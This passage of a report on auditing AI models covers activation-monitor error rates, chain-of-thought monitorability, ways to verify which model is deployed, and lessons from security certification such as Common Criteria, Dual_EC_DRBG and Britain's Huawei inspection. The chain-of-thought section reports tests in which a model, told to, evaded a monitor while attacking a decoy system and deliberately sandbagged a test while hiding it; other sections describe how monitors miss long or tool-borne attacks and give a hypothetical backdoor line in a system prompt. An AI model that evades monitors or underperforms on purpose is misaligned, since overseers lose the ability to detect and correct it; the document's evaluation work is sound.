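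OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes another deployed system, which the company introduced with GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra and uses for higher-risk cases. When activations suggest that the model may be about to produce harmful content, the system pauses the answer while it is checked separately. The answer resumes if the check finds nothing wrong.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day and 100 of them are attacks. Its monitor has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Each day it produces

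- true alarms: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- false alarms: 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

Although the monitor is accurate, fewer than 1% of its alarms are real (95 of about 10,095), because harmless conversations outnumber attacks by 100,000 to one.

A second stage with a sensitivity of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1% would pass on about 90 of the 95 true alarms and 100 of the 10,000 false ones, if its errors are independent of the first stage's. Nearly half the remaining alarms would be real, but the service would miss about ten attacks a day instead of five.

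Independence is a strong assumption, since text that confuses one detector often confuses another. If the second stage wrongly confirmed 20% of the first stage's false alarms, 2,000 would remain and only about 4% of alarms would be real. Cunningham and colleagues found that scores from their probe and a text classifier were less correlated than scores from two text classifiers. This helps explain why combining a probe with a text classifier works well, but it doesn't make their errors independent. The probe in those experiments was also trained on scores from another text classifier.

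The number of false alarms an operator can accept depends on what each alarm triggers. Ten thousand a day would be too many for a team of analysts to review, but a second classifier can handle them easily. At Anthropic's refusal rate of 0.05%, the imaginary service would refuse 5,000 conversations a day. At most 100 of those could be attacks, so at least 98% of refusals would affect legitimate users, about one in every 2,000 of them.

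A false-alarm rate should also specify whether it applies to each message, conversation or task. If the 0.1% applies to each message and errors are independent, a 20-message conversation has a 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%, chance of at least one false alarm. At that rate, nearly 200,000 conversations a day would be wrongly flagged. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) raises this problem for agents, which may trigger many checks during one task. With ten independent checks, a 5% false-alarm rate per check becomes 40% per task.

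### When the traffic changes

A monitor's measured error rates apply to traffic like its test traffic and can be badly wrong for other traffic, such as longer inputs. Suppose a probe scores each token of a harmful request 10 and every other token −1, then averages the scores. A 100-token prompt that is half harmful averages 4.5. If the same 50 harmful tokens sit among 900,000 tokens of computer code, the average is about −0.999, almost the same as for harmless code. This dilution is why the simple probe for Gemini missed 99% of long attacks.

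Taking the highest score instead of the average avoids the dilution, but it makes harmless text much more likely to score high by accident. One of the probes that Kramár and colleagues built this way flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. Training on long inputs also worked, but it required 22 times the training resources.

A monitor's alarm threshold may not work as intended when an agent uses new tools. Gao tested monitors on an agent, built on a model with 7 billion weights, that met prompt injections in the results its tools returned. One monitor had an AUC of 0.92, but at a threshold chosen beforehand to keep false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the injected instruction. Two other monitors, set for 10% false alarms, had false-alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on the test cases. The AUC summarises performance over all thresholds, including many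 that no operator would use, so a monitor can have a high AUC and still fail at the strict thresholds a live service needs. The test was small, and Gao labels the evidence insufficient because the plan had called for at least 40 attack cases.

Setting a strict threshold also takes a lot of harmless data. Suppose an operator sets the threshold at the highest score among m independent harmless cases. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most α, the operator needs

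(1 − α)ᵐ ≤ 0.05

That means 59 cases for a rate of 5%, and about 3,000 for the 0.1% in the example. Another of Gao's tests, on an agent that uses websites, had only 23 suitable cases. That was too few even for a rate of 10%, so Gao declined to set a threshold.

Languages also need their own tests. None of the nine test sets for Gemini isolates a language that was missing from the training data, so the results do not support claims about such a language. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) cites earlier evidence that adding an instruction after the user's message, before reading the activations, improves monitoring on unfamiliar data. It investigates which part of the instruction causes the improvement.

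The model changes too. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that a probe is fitted to one saved version of a model, and that earlier research had not systematically tested whether probes stay reliable after routine updates. OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model. A supplier that updates its model but keeps the old probe therefore needs to measure the probe's error rates again.

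### Monitoring the chain of thought

A monitor can also read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that this can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. The monitor is usually another language model, so it takes more compute than a probe, but it can explain an alarm in words and may catch misbehaviour that no probe was trained to detect.

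The method works only if the model writes down the reasoning that matters. Gizmodo recalls that a 2025 paper, with several OpenAI researchers among its authors, called it valuable but "fragile". In September 2026, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability for GPT-6 Astra compared with earlier models. Its system card gives several signs of this:

- Astra writes less. Its chains of thought are shorter and more often empty, and much of the gap with GPT-5.6 Sol closes when researchers compare longer chains of equal length.
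- It has more control over what it writes. Asked to follow a rule about its reasoning text, such as using only lowercase letters, Astra complied in 60.9% of chains between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. GPT-5.6 Sol complied in 16.1%.
- It can do more without writing anything. AISI measured this with competition mathematics, using the length of problem that a model solves half the time with no written reasoning. The figure was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, though AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

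OpenAI then tested how this affects detection. In one experiment, it told Astra to attack a decoy system. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught every successful attack when the prompt did not mention monitoring, but substantially fewer when it did. A monitor that could also see the model's actions caught them all.

Sandbagging was much harder to catch, because a deliberate wrong answer looks like an honest mistake. OpenAI told the models to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that they were doing so. The chain-of-thought monitor caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors, but nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitor, which sees the whole exchange, caught almost none from either model.

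These results come largely from unusually hostile tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, as its *Safety overview* (2026) stresses. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text. When Astra secretly worked on hard mathematics during a coding task, a monitor with a full view noticed every time.

According to Fortune (2026), outside experts worry more that Astra's looped design, which passes data through the same layers repeatedly, will encourage other companies to build models whose reasoning nobody can read. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. OpenAI says it is quite confident that the architecture does not explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. It has also released many of its monitorability tests so that other developers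 can report comparable results, although some of the tests depend on private data.

OpenAI names activation monitoring as one possible alternative. A probe can still read activations when the chain of thought is empty. But the probes now in use mostly detect harmful requests and content, for which developers can collect thousands of labelled examples. No comparable collection exists for concealed sabotage. In the sandbagging game, the deception probes gave too many misleading scores for the investigators to trust them.

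### What a claim about a monitor has to disclose

Gao lists eight things that determine what a claim about an activation monitor means, including what the monitor detects, when it reads the activations, what counts as one case and how the operator set the threshold. The table applies most of them to the fictional Assistant 4.2 and adds some that the deployed systems show are necessary.

| Disclosure | Example |
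|---|---|
| Target | Requests for working malware, in English, up to 100,000 tokens |
| Coverage | Version 4.2 only; all traffic except one older interface |
| Timing and response | Scores each input before the model answers; an alarm blocks the answer |
| Unit | One conversation, however many messages it contains |
| False alarms | 8 in 10,000 harmless conversations, sampled from last month's traffic |
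| Detection | At the same threshold, 190 of 200 short attacks and 150 of 200 attacks spread over several turns |
| Testers | 500 hours, by outsiders who knew how the monitor worked |
| Comparison | A text classifier with the same false-alarm rate caught 180 and 160 |
| Cost | 1% more computing, plus two analysts to review disputed blocks |

Comparing the probe with a text classifier shows whether reading the model's internals improves detection. If the classifier detects attacks just as well, the supplier may still prefer the probe because it is cheaper, but the claim should then be about cost.

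OpenAI's account of its misalignment monitor, which reads Astra's chain of thought and actions, is a good example of disclosing what a monitor covers. The monitor does not cover Astra in one of OpenAI's APIs. For some requests in another API, it can raise an alert but cannot pause the conversation. It also runs alongside the model, so a harmful action may finish before the monitor intervenes.

Published evidence on activation monitors is less complete. Cunningham and colleagues give a refusal rate from live traffic, but their detection results come from organised attacks. Kramár and colleagues report both false positives and false negatives, but only on test sets. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which proposes a minimal security standard for AI models, recommends activation monitors as one layer of defence and notes that they need calibration and validation.

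An operator can estimate how many alarms are false by having people review a sample of them, but that sample contains no missed attacks. To measure the monitor's sensitivity in service, the operator has to send test attacks through the live system at intervals and count how many the monitor flags. A claim that covers a whole year would also need records showing that the monitor ran at the stated threshold throughout.

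## How can an outsider know that the inspected model is the one in use?

A backdoor scan, a sandbagging test and a monitor's error rates each cover one model in one set-up. Most customers use a model over the internet and cannot see which model is running. If an assessor is 95% confident in a finding but only 80% confident that the inspected model is the deployed one, they can give customers only about 76% confidence that the finding applies to the model they use (0.95 × 0.80, if the two doubts are independent).

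A mismatch need not involve an attacker. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, lists ways for a provider to save money that customers are unlikely to notice, such as using a smaller model at busy times or reusing an old answer to a similar question. Seven parts of a system can differ between inspection and use:

- Weights: the provider retrains the model or replaces it with a smaller one.
- Numerical precision: the inspectors saw 16-bit weights, but the servers run a version rounded to 4 bits.
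- Adapters: an adapter is a small set of extra weights that the software adds to the original ones. For a matrix of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, a typical small adapter has 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many, and leaves the original file untouched.
- System prompt: the operator changes the standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation.
- Tools: the model gains access to the web or to a customer's files.
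- Filters: the operator loosens or removes a classifier that blocks harmful requests.
- Routing: the service sends some requests to the inspected model and others to a cheaper one.

### Hashes and signatures

The simplest way to identify a model is a cryptographic hash. A function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 256 bits. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody knows a feasible way to make a second file that matches it. The inspectors put the hash of the weights file in their report, and the developer signs it with a private key, so anyone with the public key can confirm where it came from. Before loading the weights, the serving software computes the hash again and stops if it differs.

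That last check runs on the operator's machine, so an outsider has only the operator's word that it happened. Britain's evaluation centre for Huawei equipment had similar difficulty matching the source code it inspected to the software running in telephone networks.

A hash can also change when the model's behaviour barely does. Suppose a layer has the weights 1.003 and −2.998 for its first output, and 0.501 and 1.996 for its second. If negative results are replaced by zero, the input (2, 1) produces (0, 2.998). Rounding the weights to two decimal places gives 1.00, −3.00, 0.50 and 2.00, and the output becomes (0, 3). The difference is less than 0.1%, but the new file has a different hash. An outsider can't tell from the hash whether the operator rounded the weights or replaced the model. Even if the outputs change little on average, the model may behave differently on a rare trigger.

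An assistant's behavior can also change while its weights stay the same. Suppose the operator of the fictional Assistant 4.2 adds one line to its system prompt: "If the user mentions Project Heron, leave out the password check." The assistant now writes faulty code in response to a secret phrase, as a backdoored model would, but the hash of its weights is unchanged.

The remedy is to hash a list of everything that affects behaviour:

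manifest hash = H(h_weights ‖ h_adapters ‖ h_prompt ‖ h_tools ‖ h_filters ‖ h_routing)

Here H is the hash function, each h is the hash of one component, and ‖ means joining the strings. The weights file and its settings fix the precision. The Project Heron line would change h_prompt and the manifest hash but not h_weights, so a reader could see which findings need rechecking. A prompt that includes today's date would change the hash every day, so the operator should hash the template and state which fields vary.

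### Hardware attestation

Attestation moves the check out of the operator's hands. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts and isolates from the machine's owner. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that uses such environments for both the audit and the later service:

1. The environment starts from a published software image. The chip records hashes of its firmware and the image and signs them with a key that cannot leave the chip.
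2. The developer and the auditor check this signature. The developer then sends the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends the encrypted test code and data.
3. The software inside hashes all of these, runs the test and publishes a signed statement that ties the result to the hashes.
4. Another environment later loads the weights for customers, and stops if their hash does not match the published one. Customers check its attestation before sending encrypted prompts, and each answer comes with a signed link to the audit result.

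As an optional first step, the environment itself rounds the weights and signs a statement linking the hash of the original file to the hash of the rounded one. An outsider then knows that the rounded file came from the original, but not that a finding about one holds for the other.

The team ran 500 prompts per benchmark on Llama 3.1 8B, using Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU.

| | Enclave on CPU | CPU, same number of cores | GPU |
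|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 4-bit | 4-bit | 16-bit |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic outputs | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much per token as the GPU, but most of the difference came from using a CPU. The 21.7-fold overhead that Schnabl and colleagues report is for the CPU without an enclave. They expect an overhead of perhaps five times with GPUs that support confidential computing. The small gap in accuracy between the first two columns could easily be due to chance with 500 questions. The larger gap to the GPU reflects rounding and a different context size, which is a reason not to assume that an audit of a rounded model covers the original.

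This prototype is the most concrete evidence so far of what an attested audit costs. It ran standard benchmarks on a small open-weight model, not a commercial service, and did not inspect activations. In principle, the auditor's code could run a backdoor scanner instead of a benchmark, since the environment holds the full weights.

Attestation requires customers to trust the chip's maker, and Schnabl and colleagues cite published attacks on such hardware, including ones that exploit side channels (leaks through timing or power use) and memory aliasing. Song writes that the method ties a service to particular GPUs and does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. A signed measurement identifies the software but doesn't show that it is sound, so someone still has to read the published code. Filters and routing often run on other machines, which an attestation of the model server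 doesn't cover.

Companies have other reasons to adopt this hardware. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents it as a way to protect model weights and users' data. A company that built a system for that purpose would still have to publish the system's measurements before an outsider could use it to check which model is running.

### Statistical comparison of outputs

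An outsider without any cooperation from the provider can compare the service's answers with those of the model it claims to run. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) sets this up as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that for every prompt x,

P_actual(y | x) = P_claimed(y | x)

where y is the answer. The auditor sends prompts and checks whether the answers are plausible draws from the claimed model.

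A provider that uses a substitute model for only some answers is hard to detect. Suppose an auditor measures how surprising each answer is under the claimed model, as −log P(y | x). Answers from the claimed model average 100, and answers from the substitute average 130. If the substitute writes 10% of the answers, the overall average rises only to 103. An honest provider could cause the same rise by using a higher temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words.

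*API-TAIL* (2026) handles this by finding the temperature that best fits the whole batch of answers, then looking for an excess of very surprising ones. Its trials used 143,955 responses, including some from 26 honest services running two open-weight models. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on every honest service. When 10% of the answers came from a substitute model, the test caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The test is useful for choosing which providers to investigate, but an auditor who ran it once on all 26 honest services could wrongly accuse about two of them (26 × 0.069 ≈ 1.8).

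A provider could also cheat the test by recognising specially constructed audit questions and sending them to the genuine model, so audit questions should look like ordinary traffic (*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, 2025).

Statistical comparison can catch a provider that substitutes a cheaper model, but it gives almost no protection against one that has planted a backdoor, because a backdoored model answers ordinary prompts normally.

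An auditor who holds the weights can rerun selected requests and compare the activations with fingerprints that the provider recorded. Song notes that this requires the weights, the full prompt and the random seed, none of which the customers of a closed model have. A government institute that had inspected the model might have all three.

### Proofs of correct inference

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust either the operator or the chip maker. The provider publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. For each request, the provider computes a proof that the committed weights lead to the answer. Anyone can check this proof against the commitment. If the proof is zero-knowledge, checking it reveals nothing else about the weights.

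Until recently this was far too slow. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, proving 2,000 tokens separately would take about 18 days. Two systems from November 2026 are much faster. Anthropic released one, FlashProve, with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare (performance reported in Help Net Security, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, 2026). *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes the other.

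| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion weights |
| Cost of proving, relative to running the model | About 72 times, rising to 94 | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of one proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check it | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | 19 seconds on one core |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

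Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents. An auditor could afford that for a sample of requests, but few providers would pay it for every request. Each Sable proof also leaks a little information, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights, so Sable suits only models whose weights are already public.

Both systems prove answers from a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, which is not how providers normally run models. Sable's version picks the same most likely next token as the ordinary model at 86.3% of positions. For FlashProve, Solberg reports disagreement at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. If disagreements are independent and occur at 6.8% of positions, a 100-token answer would match throughout less than once in 1,000 times (0.932¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0009). Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually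 Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary answers matched FlashProve's version at every position. An honest provider would therefore have to switch to the whole-number model to prove its answers.

FlashProve also handles at most 1,024 tokens of context and requires the model to generate text without randomness, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). According to Solberg, each proof checks only one token of the answer by default. An optional setting checks every token against a looser standard.

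Song's FlashProve-Next, which is not an Anthropic project despite its name, tries to prove the ordinary computation by spot checks. If a fraction σ of the work is wrong and the proof samples k pieces at random, the chance of catching it is

1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ

With σ = 0.5 and k = 105, the chance that the samples miss the errors is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. It has to be that small because a dishonest provider can keep generating proofs until the samples happen to miss the errors. Even after 2⁶⁴ attempts, the provider's chance of success would be only about 2⁻⁴¹.

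This setting is meant to catch providers that cut costs, and it does not guarantee detection when less than half the work is wrong. A saboteur can insert a security hole in a program by changing far less than half of an answer. If 1% of the tokens are wrong, 105 samples miss all of them about 35% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁵), and the provider can try again. Song says the system does not protect against small changes to the output. Lowering σ to 0.1 would make proving take about 6.6 times as much computation and still not guarantee detection of changes this small. So far Song has produced full proofs only for small models, the main one with 0.6 billion weights. The work is a preprint by a single independent researcher.

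### Records of where a model came from

A hash identifies a file but doesn't show how the file was made. A bill of materials for a model lists what went into it, such as the base model, datasets, adapters and software libraries, with a version and hash for each. The developer signs the list. Training logs record, in order, which data the model saw, with what settings, and which intermediate versions the developer saved.

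These records are most useful after something goes wrong. If researchers find that a public dataset was poisoned, a buyer can look up which of its models used that dataset. The records can also show that two files with different hashes are the full and rounded versions of one model. But the signer writes the records, so a dishonest developer can leave out a dataset and sign the incomplete list.

Researchers are trying to replace the developer's word with proofs of training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers models with up to 13 billion weights. Committing to the weights took 124 to 142 seconds per billion, or roughly half an hour for the largest model. Proving a single 512-token challenge took up to 131 seconds. At that speed, covering 100 billion tokens one challenge at a time would take about 800 years, so such proofs can only sample a training run and could easily miss a few hundred poisoned documents.

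### When a finding expires

Even a perfectly identified model changes. Retraining should void nearly every finding, but repeating every inspection after each small change would be impractical. A developer could use a rule like this one:

| Change | Backdoor scan | Tests for hidden abilities | Monitor's error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights or adapter | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| Coarser rounding | Repeat | Repeat a sample | Repeat |
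| New system prompt | Keep for the weights; review the prompt | Repeat a sample | Repeat |
| New tool | Keep | Repeat where the tool adds abilities | Repeat |
| New filter or routing rule | Keep for requests that still reach the model | Keep for the same requests | Repeat |
| New type of attack published | Repeat with a scanner that covers it | Keep | Test against the new attack |

The last row matters because a finding can expire while the system stays exactly the same.

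*Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), a technical specification from the European standards body ETSI (TS 104 008), sets out a process for keeping findings current. An organisation first collects the requirements that apply to its system. It turns each one into a metric and records the metric's threshold, measurement method and frequency in a file that software can read. An assessment cycle starts after a planned trigger, such as a scheduled review or system update, or a reactive one, such as a shift in the data, falling performance or a security anomaly. Every deployment of a new model also starts an assessment.

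During a cycle, software gathers evidence and compares it with the thresholds. Evidence from a running system includes records of the loaded weights, configuration files, change logs and incident reports. The system receives a conformity status if the results meet the thresholds; otherwise, the specification requires someone to revoke or adjust that status. A certification body can connect its own software to this stream of evidence and issue what ETSI calls a "living certificate", which it can renew or withdraw automatically. A company that builds on another firm's model can also query the supplier's current status and include it in its own assessment.

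For Assistant 4.2, the requirement might be that the weights contain no backdoor of a stated type. The metric would be the number of triggers the scanner confirms, with a threshold of zero, and a new weights hash would start a scan. The operator would also have to decide whether the old status stands while the scan runs. During the delay between a change and the withdrawal of outdated claims (the invalidation latency), customers rely on a finding about a different model.

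ETSI's process depends on genuine evidence, but the provider runs the systems that collect it. The specification makes the provider liable for the integrity of evidence it supplies for certification, which deters falsification but does not help a certification body detect it. Attested hashes of the loaded weights and configuration would make a false record much harder to produce.

Some findings are also easier to check automatically than others. A developer can run a scanner or a set of test attacks at every update. But the investigators in the sandbagging game spent 240 hours on five models, and much of that work required judgement that no threshold could replace. A developer that updates its model every few weeks would have to repeat such an investigation each time, let the finding lapse, or argue that the update was too small to matter.

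## What have other security disciplines learned from inspecting internals?

Evaluators have inspected the insides of software, chips and network equipment for decades. Like AI inspectors, they have to decide what a finding covers, how deeply to look, and how to tie the result to the product that customers receive. This work is difficult even though they usually have source code that people can read.

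### Common Criteria

Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) is an international standard for evaluating IT products such as smart cards, firewalls and operating systems. No buyer can fully understand a complex product alone. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) describes Common Criteria as a way to give buyers structured evidence from a third party.

An evaluation begins with a security target, a document in which the vendor identifies the product's version and configuration, the threats it faces, the assumptions about its surroundings and the security functions it claims to have. A protection profile is a similar document for a whole class of products, such as firewalls. A buyer can compare two products against the same requirements if their security targets conform to the same profile. A licensed laboratory, usually paid by the vendor, evaluates the product. A national agency, such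 as Germany's BSI, reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

The security target also sets the depth of the evaluation. Common Criteria (2022) defines seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs), each stricter than the one below it.

| Level | What the vendor shows the laboratory | Tests and assumed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | A basic description of the interfaces; user guidance | Independent tests and a search for publicly known flaws |
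| EAL2 | A basic design and a description of the security architecture | The laboratory also repeats a sample of the vendor's tests; attacker with basic ability |
| EAL3 | A fuller design; controls on the development site | Tests also cover the design; same attacker |
| EAL4 | A modular design and the source code of the security functions | Attacker with "enhanced-basic" ability |
| EAL5 | A semi-formal design and well-structured code | Attacker with moderate ability |
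| EAL6 | A formal model of selected security rules; a complete mapping from design to code | Attacker with high ability |
| EAL7 | A formal specification and a formal high-level design | The laboratory repeats all the vendor's tests; same attacker as EAL6 |

A semi-formal design uses a notation with fixed rules, such as a strict type of diagram, while a formal design uses mathematics, which makes proof possible. For example, if no user can read a file above their clearance when the system starts, and a proof shows that no operation can break this rule, then the rule always holds. The proof applies to the mathematical description, and even EAL7 doesn't require a proof about the source code. Evaluators connect the code to the design by mapping one to the other and testing.

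The laboratory first analyses source code at EAL4, and then only a subset of it. The standard describes EAL4 as the highest level that vendors are likely to find economical for an existing product line. EAL7 is currently practical only for products with a narrow security function that suits extensive formal analysis.

A certificate means that the product, in the stated configuration, met its security target when evaluated to the stated depth. The product may still have vulnerabilities, and the target may have been undemanding. In 2002, Windows 2000 received an EAL4 certificate against a protection profile that assumed well-managed, non-hostile users, so the certificate gave a company little reason to think that the system would withstand a determined attacker on the internet.

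The seven levels also don't require vendors to fix flaws found after certification. Vendors often add this requirement voluntarily, which is one reason certificates read "EAL4+".

### Why countries stopped recognising the higher levels

Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, member countries accept each other's certificates, so a vendor doesn't have to repeat an evaluation in every market. Members used to accept certificates up to EAL4. Since 2014 they have accepted them only up to EAL2, unless the certificate is based on a protection profile that members developed together.

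EAL4 evaluations were slow and expensive, and their results were hard to compare. The levels set out the kinds of evidence a laboratory must examine, but not which tests to run on a firewall or a printer. Two laboratories could therefore do quite different work and award the same level. A shared profile can come with a list of tests for one type of product. The 2022 edition also formalises "exact conformance", which bars an evaluation from going beyond the profile's scope.

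European agencies kept recognising each other's higher-level certificates for smart cards and similar devices. In that narrow field, laboratories, chip makers and agencies share a catalogue of attacks and a method for rating them. This suggests that deep inspection went unrecognised elsewhere mainly because people hadn't agreed on how to do it.

### Validating cryptographic modules

Cryptographic modules are the chips and software libraries that encrypt data, sign documents and generate keys. US federal agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive information have to buy modules validated under the FIPS 140 standard, whose current version, FIPS 140-3, dates from 2019. An accredited laboratory reads the vendor's documents and source code and tests the module. NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security review the laboratory's report and issue a certificate, which names the module's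 version and the environments in which the laboratory tested it.

The standard has four levels, which differ mostly in physical protection and in how users prove their identity. For example, level 2 requires a module to show signs if someone tampers with it, and level 4 requires it to detect a break-in attempt from any direction and erase its keys.

These laboratories have an advantage that AI inspectors lack, because many cryptographic algorithms have exactly one right answer for each input. For example, every correct version of the AES-128 cipher encrypts the input bytes 00 11 22 ... ff with the key bytes 00 01 02 ... 0f to a block that begins 69 c4 e0 d8. A laboratory can run many such tests and check the answers automatically.

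Passing these tests doesn't guarantee that a module works. In December 2013 the developers of OpenSSL, a widely used library, announced that a bug in their validated module prevented one of its random number generators from working at all in normal use. The generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, had passed the required tests. Its design also had a more serious problem.

### The backdoor that inspection could not prove

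In 2006, NIST published Dual_EC_DRBG as one of four approved designs for random number generators that turn a short secret state into a long stream of numbers outsiders should not be able to predict. The generator relies on two constants, P and Q, and the standard gave their values without explaining how they were chosen.

A toy version with small numbers shows how such constants can hide a backdoor. Let P = 10 and Q = 5, and after every calculation keep only the remainder on division by 23 (written "mod 23"). At each step the generator raises P to the power of its current state to get a new state, then raises Q to the power of the new state to get its output. Starting from state 4:

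- first step: the new state is 10⁴ mod 23 = 18, and the output is 5¹⁸ mod 23 = 6
- second step: the new state is 10¹⁸ mod 23 = 9, and the output is 5⁹ mod 23 = 11

An outsider sees only the outputs, 6 and 11. But the designer chose P so that P = Q³ mod 23, and can therefore cube the first output to get the generator's next state, 6³ mod 23 = 9. This works because cubing Q¹⁸ gives the same result, mod 23, as raising P to the power of 18. From then on, the designer can predict every output.

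In the toy version, anyone can find the exponent 3 by trial and error. The real generator uses points on an elliptic curve, where finding the equivalent secret number would take around 2¹²⁸ steps. It also drops 16 bits from each output, so someone who knows the secret has to try about 65,000 possibilities to recover them, which a computer can do quickly.

In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out that whoever chose P and Q could know this number, though they did not claim that anyone did. No feasible inspection of the standard, or of software that followed it, could show whether anyone knew it, because constants built around a secret look just like constants chosen at random.

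Leaked documents, rather than mathematical analysis, changed people's minds. In September 2013 newspapers reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, which suggested that the US National Security Agency had engineered the weakness. NIST advised against using the generator that month and later withdrew it. In 2015 the network company Juniper disclosed that it had found unauthorised code in its firewalls, and researchers established that someone had replaced the constant Q in its version of the generator. An inspector could spot this change by comparing two versions of the software, but the new constant looked no more suspicious than the old one.

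Laboratories checked that cryptographic modules followed the specification, but the suspected flaw in Dual_EC_DRBG was in the specification itself. A module could implement it perfectly and be certified with the suspected backdoor intact. Cryptographers now prefer constants generated by a public procedure, such as hashing a stated phrase, because this gives a designer little freedom to choose constants based on a secret. Training a neural network with random numbers from a source outside the supplier would serve the same purpose.

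### Britain's inspection of Huawei

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 to examine the Chinese company's equipment for British telephone networks. Huawei owned and funded the centre. Its staff, who numbered 39 at the end of 2019, needed the same security clearance as intelligence officers, and Britain's NCSC approved the centre's work programme. From 2014 a board chaired by the head of the NCSC, with a Huawei executive as deputy chair, reported each year to the government's National Security Adviser.

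HCSEC had the source code, and its analysts looked for vulnerabilities and judged Huawei's engineering against good industry practice and the company's own coding rules. They reported the results to the NCSC, the network operators and Huawei, but HCSEC did not certify products as secure. The operators had to decide how to manage the risks.

At first the HCSEC Oversight Board was satisfied, and its *2016 Annual Report* (2016) concluded that HCSEC had met its obligation to provide assurance that the risks to national security were under control. But Huawei was giving HCSEC only part of its source code at the time. According to the board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020), this was why an attempt in 2011 had failed to show that the code HCSEC reviewed produced the software running in British networks. In December 2016, Huawei agreed to supply all of its source code.

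Telephone equipment runs a binary, a machine-readable program that software tools build from source code. To check that Huawei's shipped binary came from the source it had reviewed, HCSEC needed to build its own binary from that source and explain any differences from Huawei's. The board called this binary equivalence. It requires a repeatable build, in which the same source, tools and settings always give the same result.

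Huawei's builds were not repeatable. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* describes an analysis of four products that found this problem in different product lines. After considerable effort, the engineers could rebuild one of the four. A year later, no British operator had been able to install that version, because it depended on other software versions their networks lacked. The board's *Annual Report 2019* attributed the problem to Huawei's engineering. Some build tools gave different results each time they ran, and the virtual machines used for builds contained leftovers from earlier builds.

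| Report | Year of technical work | Product evaluations | Progress on binary equivalence | Overall conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2018 | 2017 | 27 | One product rebuilt, not yet in use | Limited assurance |
| March 2019 | 2018 | 39 | That version could not be installed; work on three others unfinished | Limited assurance |
| September 2020 | 2019 | 42 | Eight builds verified | Limited assurance |
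| June 2021 | 2020 | 24 | Eight builds met the NCSC's expectations | "No overall improvement" in product quality |

The last of these, the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021), does not use the phrase "limited assurance". The Board expected new telecoms security legislation to improve the assurance the NCSC could give.

Verifying the eight builds showed that HCSEC had inspected the right code, but not that the code was good. In 2018 the centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators, and the number rose significantly in 2019. Many were serious but ordinary, such as default passwords, weak cryptography, and memory errors in software that anyone on the public network could reach. In 2019 operators had to take what the board called "extraordinary action" over critical flaws in fixed-line equipment. While fixing these flaws, Huawei added a command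 that switched off some of the product's other defences.

The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. That judgement covers only the flaws HCSEC found, and HCSEC may have missed others. A deliberate backdoor would also be hard to recognise among hundreds of accidental flaws, because an attacker could use an ordinary memory error as a backdoor.

"Limited assurance" also had a positive side. The board could offer it only because HCSEC understood the defects fairly well, so in an emergency the NCSC could tell Huawei what to repair. Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* argued that finding these issues showed the arrangement was working properly. The board agreed, but did not share Huawei's confidence that its engineering was improving.

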